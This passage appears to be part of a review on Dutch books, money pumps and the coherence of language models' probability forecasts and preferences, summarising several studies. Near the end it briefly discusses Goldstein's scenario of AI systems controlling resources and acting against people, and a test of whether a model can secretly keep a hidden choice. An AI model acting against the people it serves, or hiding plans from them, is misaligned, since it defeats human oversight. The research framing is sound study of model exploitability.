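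This spares traders from hunting for logical errors. Dudík and colleagues argue that a prediction market should reward information rather than computing power. They tested the method on more than 300,000 probability judgments from a survey about the 2008 US election and report that removing arbitrage helped the market combine information. *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*, by Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, describes a later use of the method with real users, who could build any of millions of predictions about the 2012 elections.

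The program only finds violations of the rules it can check, so some arbitrage may remain. Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016) set out to remove the rest in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*. They describe the possible results with constraints on variables that must be 0 or 1. In the 2010 US college basketball tournament, for example, Duke and Cornell could each win between zero and six games, but they would have met in the fifth round if both had reached it. One constraint per team requires it to finish with exactly one number of wins, and a third allows at most one of the two teams to win five or more games. Together, the three constraints allow exactly the possible pairs of totals.

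The program then looks for the nearest coherent prices:

1. It starts with a few possible tournament results and finds the mixture of them whose prices are closest to the market's.
2. It asks an integer-programming solver, software that searches for the best solution in whole numbers, which other possible result would bring the mixture closer.
3. It adds that result and finds the best mixture again.
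4. It stops when it can guarantee most of the available arbitrage profit, or when the prices are already close enough to coherent.

Prices move as the program trades, so the largest error in a single probability no longer gives the arbitrage profit. Kroer and colleagues instead use a Bregman divergence, chosen so that the distance to the nearest coherent prices equals the largest profit an arbitrageur could guarantee.

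They tested the method by replaying 63,689 bets from Predictalot, a play-money market that Yahoo ran for the 2010 tournament. They measured accuracy by the logarithm of the probability that the prices gave to the actual outcome. Over the whole tournament, the new method improved this score by a median of 3.3% compared with constraint generation alone when averaged over all the quantities in the market, and by 2.2% when averaged over the bets that people had bought.

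The overall gains were small partly because the full method rarely had time to finish. Kroer and colleagues allowed 30 minutes for each attempt, and none finished until 45 of the 63 games were over, when 262,144 outcomes were still possible. Before then, the solver could help only by identifying bets that the completed games had already decided. After that point, the median improvements were 38% and 9%.

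The replay also assumed that people would have made the same bets at different prices, and the researchers had to guess the highest price each bettor would have paid. The direction of the result is still plausible, since a bet on one team carries information about its rivals that separate markets don't use. But early in the tournament, when the most outcomes were still possible, removing all the arbitrage took more computing time than the researchers had allowed.

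## Dutch books against language model forecasts

Hanson's market maker takes all its prices from one probability distribution, but a language model generates each probability as a new piece of text, so its answers to different questions may not fit a single distribution.

*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) predicted that the way language models handle the word "not" would leave them open to Dutch books, because the probabilities a model gives to a statement and its negation can add up to less than 1. Zhu and Griffiths reported incoherent probability judgments the same year, though only for simple pairs of events. Later studies have used realistic forecasting questions.

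### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen, using their measure of arbitrage profit, the largest sure profit per unit of total stake. They drew 50 trading dates from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each date, making 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, the model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns, but not its name, and gave the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Four basic ranges combine to give 14 such questions, and the laws of probability link the answers.

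Andrews and Sarkar asked each question in a separate session, so the model had no access to its other answers. This resembles ordinary use, in which different people ask a model about related things. They collected 365,100 forecasts across all variations.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the most coherent, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.0021. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.1994. Making Mistral's answers coherent would therefore require moving at least one of the 14 probabilities by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B. Even 0.2 points is too large to come from rounding. The profit against GPT-OSS-120B was at least 0.1% of the stake on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 1% on six.

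The models differed much less in accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. The scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. This is probably partly because the Brier score averages over all 14 answers, while the arbitrage profit depends on the largest error. A 20-point error in one of 14 probabilities adds only about 0.003 to the expected Brier score.

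The two rankings still agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings). More coherent models tended to be more accurate, but this doesn't show that making a model more coherent would improve its forecasts, because generally more capable models may do better on both measures.

The 0.1994 is a computed loss. The study didn't offer any of these models a bet, so it provides no evidence on whether Mistral Small 3.2 would accept the trades behind that loss.

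### Stable answers that don't fit together

Random variation explains many of the cycles in people's choices, but it seems to explain only a modest part of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. If a model gave an event a probability of 0.42 in one session and 0.38 in the next, answers from different sessions would fail to add up. But when Andrews and Sarkar put every question to GPT-OSS-120B five times, 95% of its answers were identical all five times. Averaging the five answers before looking for a Dutch book would have removed much of any random error, yet it reduced the profit only modestly.

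The model therefore gives stable answers to each question, but some of them contradict one another. These contradictions are easier to exploit than random noise, because an adversary who finds inconsistent prices in one session can expect to find the same prices in the next.

Other models' forecasts may be less repeatable. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had a Gemma model and a DeepSeek model reason about the same case several times, giving a probability each time. About half the variation in a model's probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning it wrote. An adversary trading with such a model would have to ask for its price again in each new session.

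GPT-OSS-120B can also give coherent answers when it is asked the questions together. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 in a single query, the arbitrage profit fell almost to zero, about what rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also reduced the profit, but asking about pairs of events with weaker logical links increased it. The benefit therefore seems to come from showing the model how the questions are related, rather than just from asking several at once.

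Rabin and Weizsäcker's participants also did better when they were shown the combinations. But someone asking a model for a single forecast has no reason to include 13 related questions, and an adversary would have good reason to omit them.

### More links and irrelevant remarks

Questions about combinations of events made the answers less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about what two stocks would do on the same day, the arbitrage profit rose by 0.0024, which is more than GPT-OSS-120B's average profit for a single stock. Some of this increase could come just from asking more questions.

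They therefore also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how tightly the events were linked. For example, the probability that stock A lands in its lowest range should equal the sum of the probabilities that it does so while stock B lands in each of its four ranges. Sets that included all four combinations produced an average profit 0.001 higher than sets whose four combinations didn't have to add up to a particular total. When the questions paired two days of the same stock instead of two stocks, the difference was 0.002.

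Irrelevant remarks had a bigger effect, increasing the profit by up to an order of magnitude. Andrews and Sarkar added a note from the person asking for the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a mention that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes they tried made the answers significantly less coherent. The two that reduced coherence most were an expression of optimism and a note from someone who knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%".

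The gut feeling could do this if it pulls every answer toward 70%. Suppose the model would otherwise give an event 40% and its opposite 60%. Moving each answer a tenth of the way toward 70% makes them 43% and 61%. They add up to 104%, which gives an adversary a sure profit of 2 cents per dollar of stake. This wouldn't explain the effect of the coffee, which suggests no number.

Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range made the answers more coherent, but telling the model to count those frequencies itself and then apply its judgment made them much less coherent. Adding the company's name and a news headline also increased the Dutch-book profit. All these prompt experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, so the effects may differ in models that were less coherent to begin with.

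### The same questions in one chat or several

Stock returns are an unusual thing to ask a chatbot about. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, used questions about politics, economics and other public events to test three rules:

- Extensionality: two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.
- Monotonicity: an event should be at least as probable as any narrower event it includes.
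- Normalization: the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1.

They wrote ten scenarios for each rule and put them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. The table shows some of the inconsistent answers the models gave in separate chats.

| Pair of questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026 / does not | 35% / 88% | 15% / 80% | 20% / 90% |
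| An India–Pakistan conflict kills at least 1,000 / the death toll reaches four figures | 3% / 10% | 20% / 10% | 20% / 10% |
| Nvidia's stock closes below $150 / below $140 (for Qwen, $140 / $130) | 80% / 90% | 70% / 80% | 30% / 60% |

By Andrews and Sarkar's measure, Gemini's Taiwan answers lose 11.5 cents per dollar staked, and Qwen's Nvidia answers lose 15 cents. Filbry and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate violations, so the answers aren't typical.

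In separate chats, almost every model broke each rule in more than half the scenarios. When the questions came in the same chat, with the earlier answers visible, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and to one of 30 for Gemma. Qwen, the oldest of the three and the only one that doesn't reason before answering, also improved markedly. Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply the rules but have no set of beliefs that carries over from one conversation to the next.

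The high rates in separate chats may exaggerate the problem. Any difference counted as a violation, so a model that gave 10% in one chat and 11% in another would fail. Random variation could cause such a gap even if the wording had no effect. Repeating one question word for word in new chats would show how much of the violation rate is noise.

One pair of questions also isn't quite equivalent. The first is whether courts will "block" restrictions on mail-in ballots, and the second is whether they will "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers of 70% and 60% may be reasonable. Gemini's answers of 30% and 35% are harder to defend because they make striking down more likely than blocking. An adversary who bet on such a pair could face a dispute over settlement, as with the bets on Linda the bank teller.

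### Forecasts after new evidence

A model can also be inconsistent over time. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities models gave after seeing new evidence with the probabilities they should have given, based on their earlier ones. The average difference was as high as 30%.

David Lewis's Dutch book exploits this kind of mistake. If the evidence has a 50% chance of appearing, a 30-point error gives the adversary a sure gain of 15 cents on $1 tickets. The adversary has to know the later price in advance. With a model, the adversary could learn it by opening a second session and supplying the evidence there, provided the model's answers are stable enough.

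Letting a model reason before it answers can remove much of the error. Filbry and colleagues invented proteins with known statistical properties and gave models the results of measurements. In one example with four initially equally likely proteins, the correct probabilities after one measurement were 96.7% for one protein and 3.3% for another. Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% and 35.7% without reasoning, and exactly the correct figures with it.

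Some versions of the task need a computer simulation. Without a way to run one, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a simulation it hadn't run and assigned a probability of 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When it could run code, its answers in the same example were within about 1.5 percentage points of the correct ones.

These tasks supply all the probabilities needed for the calculation, but a question about Taiwan doesn't. A model can't reach a consistent answer by calculation if its starting probabilities change from one chat to the next. Reasoning also helped, though less, in a game of 20 questions, where Filbry and colleagues compared the models with updates based on the models' own judgments.

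### Whether models bet as they forecast

A model can lose money on an incoherent forecast only if it acts on that forecast. Pal and colleagues report that models in a betting market often did not bet in the direction of their own beliefs. The mismatch between beliefs and actions persisted in models that were accurate or whose probabilities matched how often events occurred.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested the connection with medical decisions. They gave four models information about a patient and asked each for the probability of a condition. In a separate session, they asked each model to either decide whether the patient had the condition or decline to make a diagnosis.

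Suppose a model gives every patient in two groups a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in only one group. If the diagnosed group turns out to have the disease more often, the model's decisions reflected information that its stated probabilities left out. Yamin and colleagues found signs of this in all 16 combinations of model and medical task.

The amount of missing information was usually modest. Taking account of the model's decisions reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but by only 5% or 6% for DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5. The estimates are imprecise, and for DeepSeek and one of the GPT-5 versions the true average could be zero. Models whose decisions matched their probabilities well didn't necessarily have coherent probabilities, so testing coherence can't replace testing behavior.

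Smolin and Wilder tested betting more directly, using 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. They presented the same decision in three ways. They told the model to act if the probability was above one-third, told it that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered it a bet that would win two points or lose one. Someone maximizing the expected score would use a threshold of one-third in all three versions.

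Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would bet. This difference largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models for which Smolin and Wilder show these thresholds. For the best models, a single stated probability also predicted their other answers and decisions almost as well as all their remaining answers combined. These findings are more encouraging than Pal and colleagues' result, perhaps because the models are newer or the tasks simpler. But the bets were hypothetical, and the points had no value outside the question.

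Reluctance to bet can protect an incoherent model from a Dutch book, as a bid-ask spread does. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to both rain and no rain, but bets only when its probability is at least ten percentage points above the price, an adversary can charge it at most 50 cents for a bet that pays $1. Selling the model both bets then brings in at most $1, and the adversary must pay out $1 whatever the weather, so it makes no profit.

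A model with coherent forecasts can also be certain to lose money if its bets don't match those forecasts. Suppose it gives 0.5 for rain and 0.5 for no rain. These forecasts are coherent, so the linear program finds no Dutch book. But if the model will pay 55 cents for a $1 ticket on either outcome, someone can sell it both tickets, and it loses 10 cents whether or not it rains.

A model can also bet against its own forecast. Suppose it gives rain a 70% chance but sells, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Its forecast implies an average loss of 20 cents. This is a bad bet but not a Dutch book, because the model still wins if the day is dry. Betting this way could also spoil an adversary's Dutch book, which works only if the model takes the side of each bet that its stated probabilities favor.

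A Dutch book also needs stakes in particular proportions, so an adversary could struggle to complete one if the model chose its own stakes. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models staked a play currency on their predictions. Qwen 3 Max Thinking generally made large bets on easy questions and tiny ones when its confidence was low, but it began one run by staking the minimum on every question.

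### Correcting forecasts afterward

Filbry and colleagues suggest keeping models consistent across conversations by giving them an explicit record of their beliefs. Another approach is to collect the forecasts and replace them with a nearby coherent set. According to Andrews and Sarkar, Paleka and colleagues (2025) had already used an arbitrage-based measure to test models' forecasts. Paleka and colleagues checked selected consistency rules instead of running a complete test. They also found that more coherent models were more accurate, and that one can improve incoherent forecasts on average without knowing what will happen.

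The rain example shows how this is possible. If it rains, forecasts of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain have squared errors of 0.16 and 0.36, a total of 0.52. Changing both forecasts to 0.5 lowers the total to 0.50. The totals are the same if it stays dry. In either case one forecast gets worse, but the other improves by more.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, tried a correction of this kind on a small model's answers to factual questions. Making the answers about statements and their negations coherent raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, but forcing two phrasings of the same statement to agree lowered it from 50% to 47%. A correction can reduce average squared error without moving more answers to the right side of 50%.

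### Training against an arbitrageur

Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the arbitrage profit as a training signal, so that a model learns to avoid incoherent answers. Dragonevskiy tested a version of this idea on small open models, measuring each model's probability by how likely it was to answer yes or no rather than asking it to state a number.

Before any training, the answers were nearly coherent by the measure Dragonevskiy had chosen in advance, and under the study's own rule the project should have ended there. Later analysis found larger inconsistencies between answers to the same question asked in Russian as yes or no and in English as true or false. Betting on the difference would earn an average of 15 cents per dollar staked for a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), 2 cents for a related model with 3 billion, and 6 cents for one with 7 billion.

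Dragonevskiy argues that training a model to predict text can itself cause this problem. Suppose two authors contribute equally to the training text, one always asserting a claim and the other always denying it. If the first author writes 60% of the formal text and 40% of the informal text, a model that predicts text perfectly will give the claim 60% in a formal setting and 40% in an informal one. An adversary can sell it a $1 ticket for 60 cents in formal language and buy one back for 40 cents in informal language, for a guaranteed profit of 20 cents. Adding more text with the same pattern wouldn't help. The argument fits the differences between languages, but Dragonevskiy acknowledges that finding such a pattern afterward doesn't test the argument.

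In the first training experiment, the model lost points for wrong answers to factual questions and for any profit an ideal arbitrageur could make from its answers. It became far more coherent, but in two of the four runs it did so partly by sacrificing accuracy. A model can avoid Dutch books by giving every claim a probability of 50%, or by being confidently wrong in a consistent way.

The second experiment therefore added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on the statements used in the bets. The table shows the computed profit per unit of stake for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on questions not used in its training.

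| Training | Statement and negation (median) | Same statement in two formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Factual questions only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Factual questions and accuracy penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Factual questions, accuracy penalty and arbitrage penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The accuracy penalty accounted for some of the improvement on negations, but only the arbitrage penalty reduced the inconsistency between formats. After training with both penalties, the model answered 85% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83% after training on factual questions alone. Training on factual questions alone also made its answers slightly less coherent.

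In a further test, a small neural network had to learn which bets were worth making. Half the sets of bets were decoys with no guaranteed profit. The network learned to raise the share of its stake on the sets that did guarantee one from about 50% to about 75%. Training against this network worked about as well as training against the ideal arbitrageur.

The results were less reliable for the 7-billion-parameter model. Training cut the negation profit from 0.118 to zero and roughly halved the profit between formats, but one of the four runs ended with only 51% accuracy on factual questions. This larger model was nearly certain of most of its answers even before training, so some of its apparent coherence was just consistent overconfidence.

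## Preference cycles and money pumps in language models

To run a money pump on a language model, an adversary first needs to know what the model prefers. Researchers usually find this out by making the model choose between two options in many separate queries. Some have found almost no cycles in the answers and others have found a lot of inconsistency, but all of these violations are static.

### Choosing between states of the world

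In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used 500 descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They gave 23 models two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent.

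They then drew random sets of three events and calculated the probability that the model's preferences among them formed a cycle. This probability fell sharply as models got larger, and was below 1% for the largest, compared with 25% if coin tosses decided each preference.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a random-utility model to the answers. It gives each event x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

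P(x,y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Like the logit chooser, an agent that fits this formula exactly shows cycles only because of noise.

A low rate of cycles doesn't necessarily protect a model from money pumps. There are about 20.7 million ways to pick three events from 500, so a rate of 0.5% would still leave more than 100,000 cycles, and an adversary needs only one that lasts. But if the cycles come from noise, most will disappear when the adversary asks again. The adversary would also have trouble trading in these events, because it couldn't deliver a parrot or a change in the law to a chatbot.

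Telling the model to answer "A" or "B" also hides any pair it can't rank, like the holidaymaker's mountain and sea weeks. Mazeika and colleagues treat confident, consistent answers as a sign that preferences are complete. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses "completeness" to mean simply the probability that the model's output is one of the options on the menu. That probability also matters in trade, because a model that names neither option hasn't accepted anything.

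### Gambles and budgets

Other researchers have given models the kinds of choices that psychologists and economists give people. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 against two models of transitive choice. The Llama versions generally satisfied transitivity, and the only violations came from the Chat and Instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions.

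This may be because the original versions were less decisive, not because the extra training made preferences less consistent. Only a fairly decisive chooser can break the triangle inequality. If a chooser picks each option between a third and two-thirds of the time, the sum can't exceed 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is 1.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak et al., 2026) tested transitivity and the other three axioms of expected utility. According to Andrews, it found widespread violations, but substantially fewer when models reasoned at greater length.

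Budget tests add prices. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on tea and coffee. When tea costs $1 and coffee costs $2, it buys two teas and four coffees. When the prices are swapped, it buys four teas and two coffees. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8, so its choices contradict each other. Economists measure such contradictions with an index based on how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove them. The index is 1 for consistent choices and 0.8 for these.

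Andrews describes a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four areas, including risk and food. The average consistency index was above 0.997 in all four, higher than for people in comparable experiments. The contradictions in its choices were tiny. Andrews cautions that each task had only two goods and that there were relatively few budgets, which gives a model few chances to contradict itself. He also cites a study by Wen in which telling a model to act as a specialist, such as a biotechnology expert, made its choices substantially less consistent.

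### When a better option wins less often

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether making an option better also makes a model more likely to choose it. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' set and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming a seven-rung ladder. In an invented example, a ladder might run from a river safe for boats, to one safe for swimming, to one safe to drink. If a model prefers the swimmable river to a new library, it should also prefer the drinkable river to the library.

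They compared every rung with 30 other statements, 20 times each, reversing the order of the options half the time. This gave seven win rates for each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement. The win rate should never fall from one rung to the next. The table shows how often a model passed this test with its reasoning mode off and on.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
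| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning made five of these six models more consistent, especially the GPT ones, but made GLM-4.5-Hybrid less consistent. The larger GPT-5.4 was less consistent than Mini both with and without reasoning, which conflicts with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that consistency grows with scale. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more consistent, but they haven't tested this.

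Confusion about which rung is better doesn't seem to cause the failures. When Ajayi and colleagues had models compare two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 with reasoning did best, at 99.4%, yet it passed only 58.6% of the tests against outside statements. Ajayi and colleagues had also dropped 46 of their 146 ladders after checking them with another model, GPT-5.5.

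The pass rate is still only a rough guide to how many cycles a model has, because it counts all failures equally, whether or not they involve a cycle. Suppose the swimmable river beats the library 90% of the time and the drinkable river beats it 85% of the time. The model fails the test, but it prefers both rivers to the library, so there is no cycle to exploit. If the rates were 60% and 40%, there would be a cycle, because the model would prefer the drinkable river to the swimmable one, the swimmable one to the library, and the library to the drinkable one.

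A model can also pass by ignoring the rungs. If it prefers any river to any library, its win rate never falls from 100%. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but the smallest share of tests in which its choices clearly followed the rungs, at 58%. Ignoring the rungs may be reasonable if one statement matters far more than the other, but a high pass rate isn't always a sign of fine judgment.

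### Why the results disagree

Mazeika and colleagues drew their events at random from a varied list, so most sets of three probably contained events that the model valued very differently. Noise rarely reverses choices between such events, but neighboring rungs are much closer together. With a noise unit of 1, the logit chooser described earlier would produce a cycle about 0.45% of the time for values of 6, 3 and 0, and 12.7% of the time for values of 2, 1 and 0. Tversky also found that fewer people leaned toward cycles when he spaced his gambles further apart.

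A ladder also gives a model more chances to fail, because each test has six steps and a single dip fails it. The average pass rate across all 16 model versions was 59.5%, which would happen if each step had an 8% chance of a dip, independently of the others. For Opus 4.6 with reasoning, the chance per step would be under 4%. The two studies' findings on how often models are inconsistent are therefore closer than their headline figures suggest, although neither figure can be converted exactly into the other.

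The disagreement about scale is harder to explain this way, because GPT-5.4 and Mini faced the same ladders. The subject of the ladders also made a large difference. Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed every test on life and species but only 47% of those on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in the human writing they learned from. Equal noise on every question wouldn't produce such a gap, though noise could have more effect on subjects where a model's preferences are weak.

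### From answers to offers

A cycle in these answers doesn't show that the model would accept the corresponding series of trades. A forced choice between two events doesn't measure what the model would pay to get the one it prefers, or let it keep what it has.

Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper constructed money pumps from language models' intransitive preferences and Dutch books from their incoherent probabilities, in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (2025). He calls these inconsistencies "directly exploitable". He mentions no settled trades, so his summary is at most evidence of a computed loss. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* similarly infers from ChatGPT's failure to recognize equivalent statements that the model was open to Dutch books.

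Andrews reports that Chadwick and colleagues repair the inconsistencies by processing the model's outputs afterward, without changing the model. For preferences, a program could do this by finding the ranking that reverses the fewest of the model's answers and trading only on that ranking. This would stop any pump that relies on a cycle, but the choice of ranking could be arbitrary. Three different rankings each reverse just one of the coffee drinker's three answers, so the program could protect her money and still leave her with the wrong cup.

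### Goldstein's argument that models must be exploitable

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024), Goldstein argues in four steps that no amount of scaling can remove these inconsistencies, because they follow from how language models produce text.

1. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. It then outputs the most probable word, which is called greedy selection, or draws one at random according to the probabilities.
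2. In an ideally rational model, the probabilities for different questions would fit together. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether a claim is true, it should give "no" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether the claim is false. Goldstein calls this semantic coherence.
3. The model remains uncertain, because it learned from text in which people give different answers.
4. When it has to give one answer to each question, the separate answers can conflict even though the probabilities behind them fit together.

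For preferences, he imagines a model that spreads its probability over four rankings of options A, B and C. The table shows which option each ranking favors in each pair.

| Ranking, best first | Probability | A or B | B or C | C or A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | A | C | C |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | B | C | C |
| Most probable answer | | A (0.6) | B (0.6) | C (0.6) |

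Every ranking is consistent, but the most probable answers form a cycle, as the advisor's choices of meeting place did. With greedy selection, the model gives the 60% answer every time, so the cycle is stable. If the model starts with B, an adversary can charge it a small fee for each swap, from B to A, then A to C, then C back to B. If the model instead sampled each answer according to its probability, it would accept all three swaps only 21.6% of the time.

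Goldstein's Dutch book works the same way. Claims A and B can't both be true, and the model is uncertain which of three sets of probabilities is right.

| Set | Model's confidence in it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The second and third sets agree only on the 30% for "A or B", so the most probable answers are 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B". Goldstein puts the model in an imaginary casino with $1,000 and asks it for a fair price for a $100 bet on each claim. The model buys the bets on A and B for $30 and $40 and sells the bet on "A or B" for $30, so it loses $40 whatever happens.

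A person with the same uncertainty could avoid this by averaging. Weighting the three sets by their probabilities gives 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which are coherent. An operator who can see a model's word probabilities could calculate these averages and use them to bet. This would work for the model Goldstein imagines, but real models may not meet his assumption of semantic coherence.

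### Where the argument falls short

Goldstein invented the probabilities in both examples. The examples show that a model could have a preference cycle, but he claims that models are guaranteed to have one, and uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee it.

If one ranking has a probability above one half, greedy selection follows it on every pair and never produces a cycle. Even without such a ranking, there may be no cycle. Suppose the options are one, two or three lumps of sugar, and the model gives a probability of 0.35 to "the less the better", 0.35 to "the more the better", and 0.3 to two lumps first, one second and three last. Two lumps beats each alternative with a probability of 0.65, and one lump beats three with the same probability. The answers all fit the ranking two, one, three, even though the model is very uncertain. Goldstein acknowledges that much depends on whether the rankings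 a model considers probable largely agree.

Goldstein says that a model that draws its answers at random is even worse off, since any two rankings are enough to produce an intransitive set of answers. But a model that follows one ranking 99% of the time and its reverse 1% of the time shows a cycle in only about 1% of sets of three options. Such a noisy chooser is harder to pump than an agent with a stable cycle. The argument also assumes that a fee doesn't change the probability of accepting a swap. In his example, a fee that lowered that probability from 60% to 49% for each swap would make a greedy model refuse every offer.

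Real models may also be inconsistent for a different reason. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, GPT-OSS-120B contradicted itself even though its answers hardly varied between sessions. Goldstein's account could explain this if the model always output its most probable answer. Otherwise, the repeated answers suggest that the model was nearly certain of each answer and that its probabilities for different questions were inconsistent with each other. It would then lack the semantic coherence that Goldstein assumes an ideal model has.

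### Goldstein's three ways out

Goldstein considers three ways a model might escape his conclusion, and he thinks one of them works. If all the questions are asked in the same conversation, the model can see that it chose A over B and B over C, and choose A over C to match. He compares this to resolute choice. The first answers would determine the rest, so a model could act as if it had one ranking in one conversation and a different ranking in the next. Filbry and colleagues' results on probabilities support him, since their models broke far fewer rules when they could see their earlier answers.

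A model might also have coherent internal beliefs that its answers don't express. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) consider whether norms of coherence apply to language models. Goldstein describes them as measuring a model's belief in a claim by how likely it is to answer yes rather than no. He replies that a belief should combine with desires to produce sensible actions, and that these internal states don't. This dispute makes little difference to an adversary, who trades on the basis of the model's answers and can take its money whatever it believes internally.

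Finally, a model could give up semantic coherence or uncertainty. It could answer some questions freely and make the rest of its answers agree with them, for example by working out its choice between A and C from its choices between A and B and between B and C. Goldstein thinks this would make it worse at predicting text, because human writers don't all follow its best guess. He also expects training to discourage extreme certainty.

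These objections are strongest for models trained only to predict text. Developers usually train models further to give answers that people prefer. Goldstein considers this irrelevant to his argument, but further training can change how certain a model is and how consistent its answers are. Dragonevskiy's arbitrage penalty nearly eliminated one kind of Dutch book against a small model without making it less accurate on new factual questions. The same training might not work as well on preferences, because certainty is easier to justify for facts than for matters of taste.

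### Reasoning before choosing

In Goldstein's examples, the model answers immediately. A model that reasons first writes out intermediate steps, and its answer depends on them. For example, it could score three cups of coffee 6, 5 and 7, then pick the higher-scoring cup from whichever two it is offered. Once the scores are written down, the most probable next word should be the name of that cup. In this case the model chooses by value by predicting the next word, although Goldstein says the two processes are too different for one to carry out the other.

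The model's choices would never form a cycle if it wrote the same scores every time, but it would be a noisy chooser again if the scores changed between sessions.

The evidence suggests that reasoning reduces inconsistency but doesn't eliminate it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which models chose almost completely rationally when they reasoned step by step. Without reasoning, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored probabilities. But in Ajayi and colleagues' harder test, even the best model with reasoning failed one time in five. *LLM Rationality*, which uses a measure unrelated to preference cycles, finds that longer reasoning helps, but with diminishing returns.

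Goldstein also suggests that if AI systems controlled large resources and began to act against people, humans might exploit the systems' inconsistency to take those resources back, by repeatedly offering them money pumps. He thinks that at first it wouldn't matter if the systems knew what was happening, as long as they still chose by word probabilities. But that knowledge could change the probabilities. A model that has just read a warning about money pumps may be much less likely to agree to the next swap. Goldstein grants that a model can avoid exploitation if it sees its earlier answers, so he suggests that keeping conversations short might be safer. But a system trusted with large resources would probably keep accounts, and could read them at the start of each conversation.

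## Trading with a language model across separate conversations

A language model keeps no record of a conversation. Each time someone adds a message to a chat, the software sends the model the whole chat again, so earlier answers can affect later ones. In a new chat, the model receives only the new message and any instructions that the developer or user adds to every chat. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) points out that the model won't recall earlier commitments or preferences unless the user supplies them again. Some chatbots store notes about their users, but the notes affect an answer only if the software sends them to the model.

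A model can't silently keep a plan between messages either. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told a model to secretly choose one of ten numbered options. They asked for its choice repeatedly, starting from the same point each time, and its answers ranged across all ten. When they instead let the model name a choice and added that to the history, its later answers matched the choice about 99% of the time. So a model that decides to stop at cup C can keep to its plan only if the plan is in the text it receives.

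### One swap per conversation

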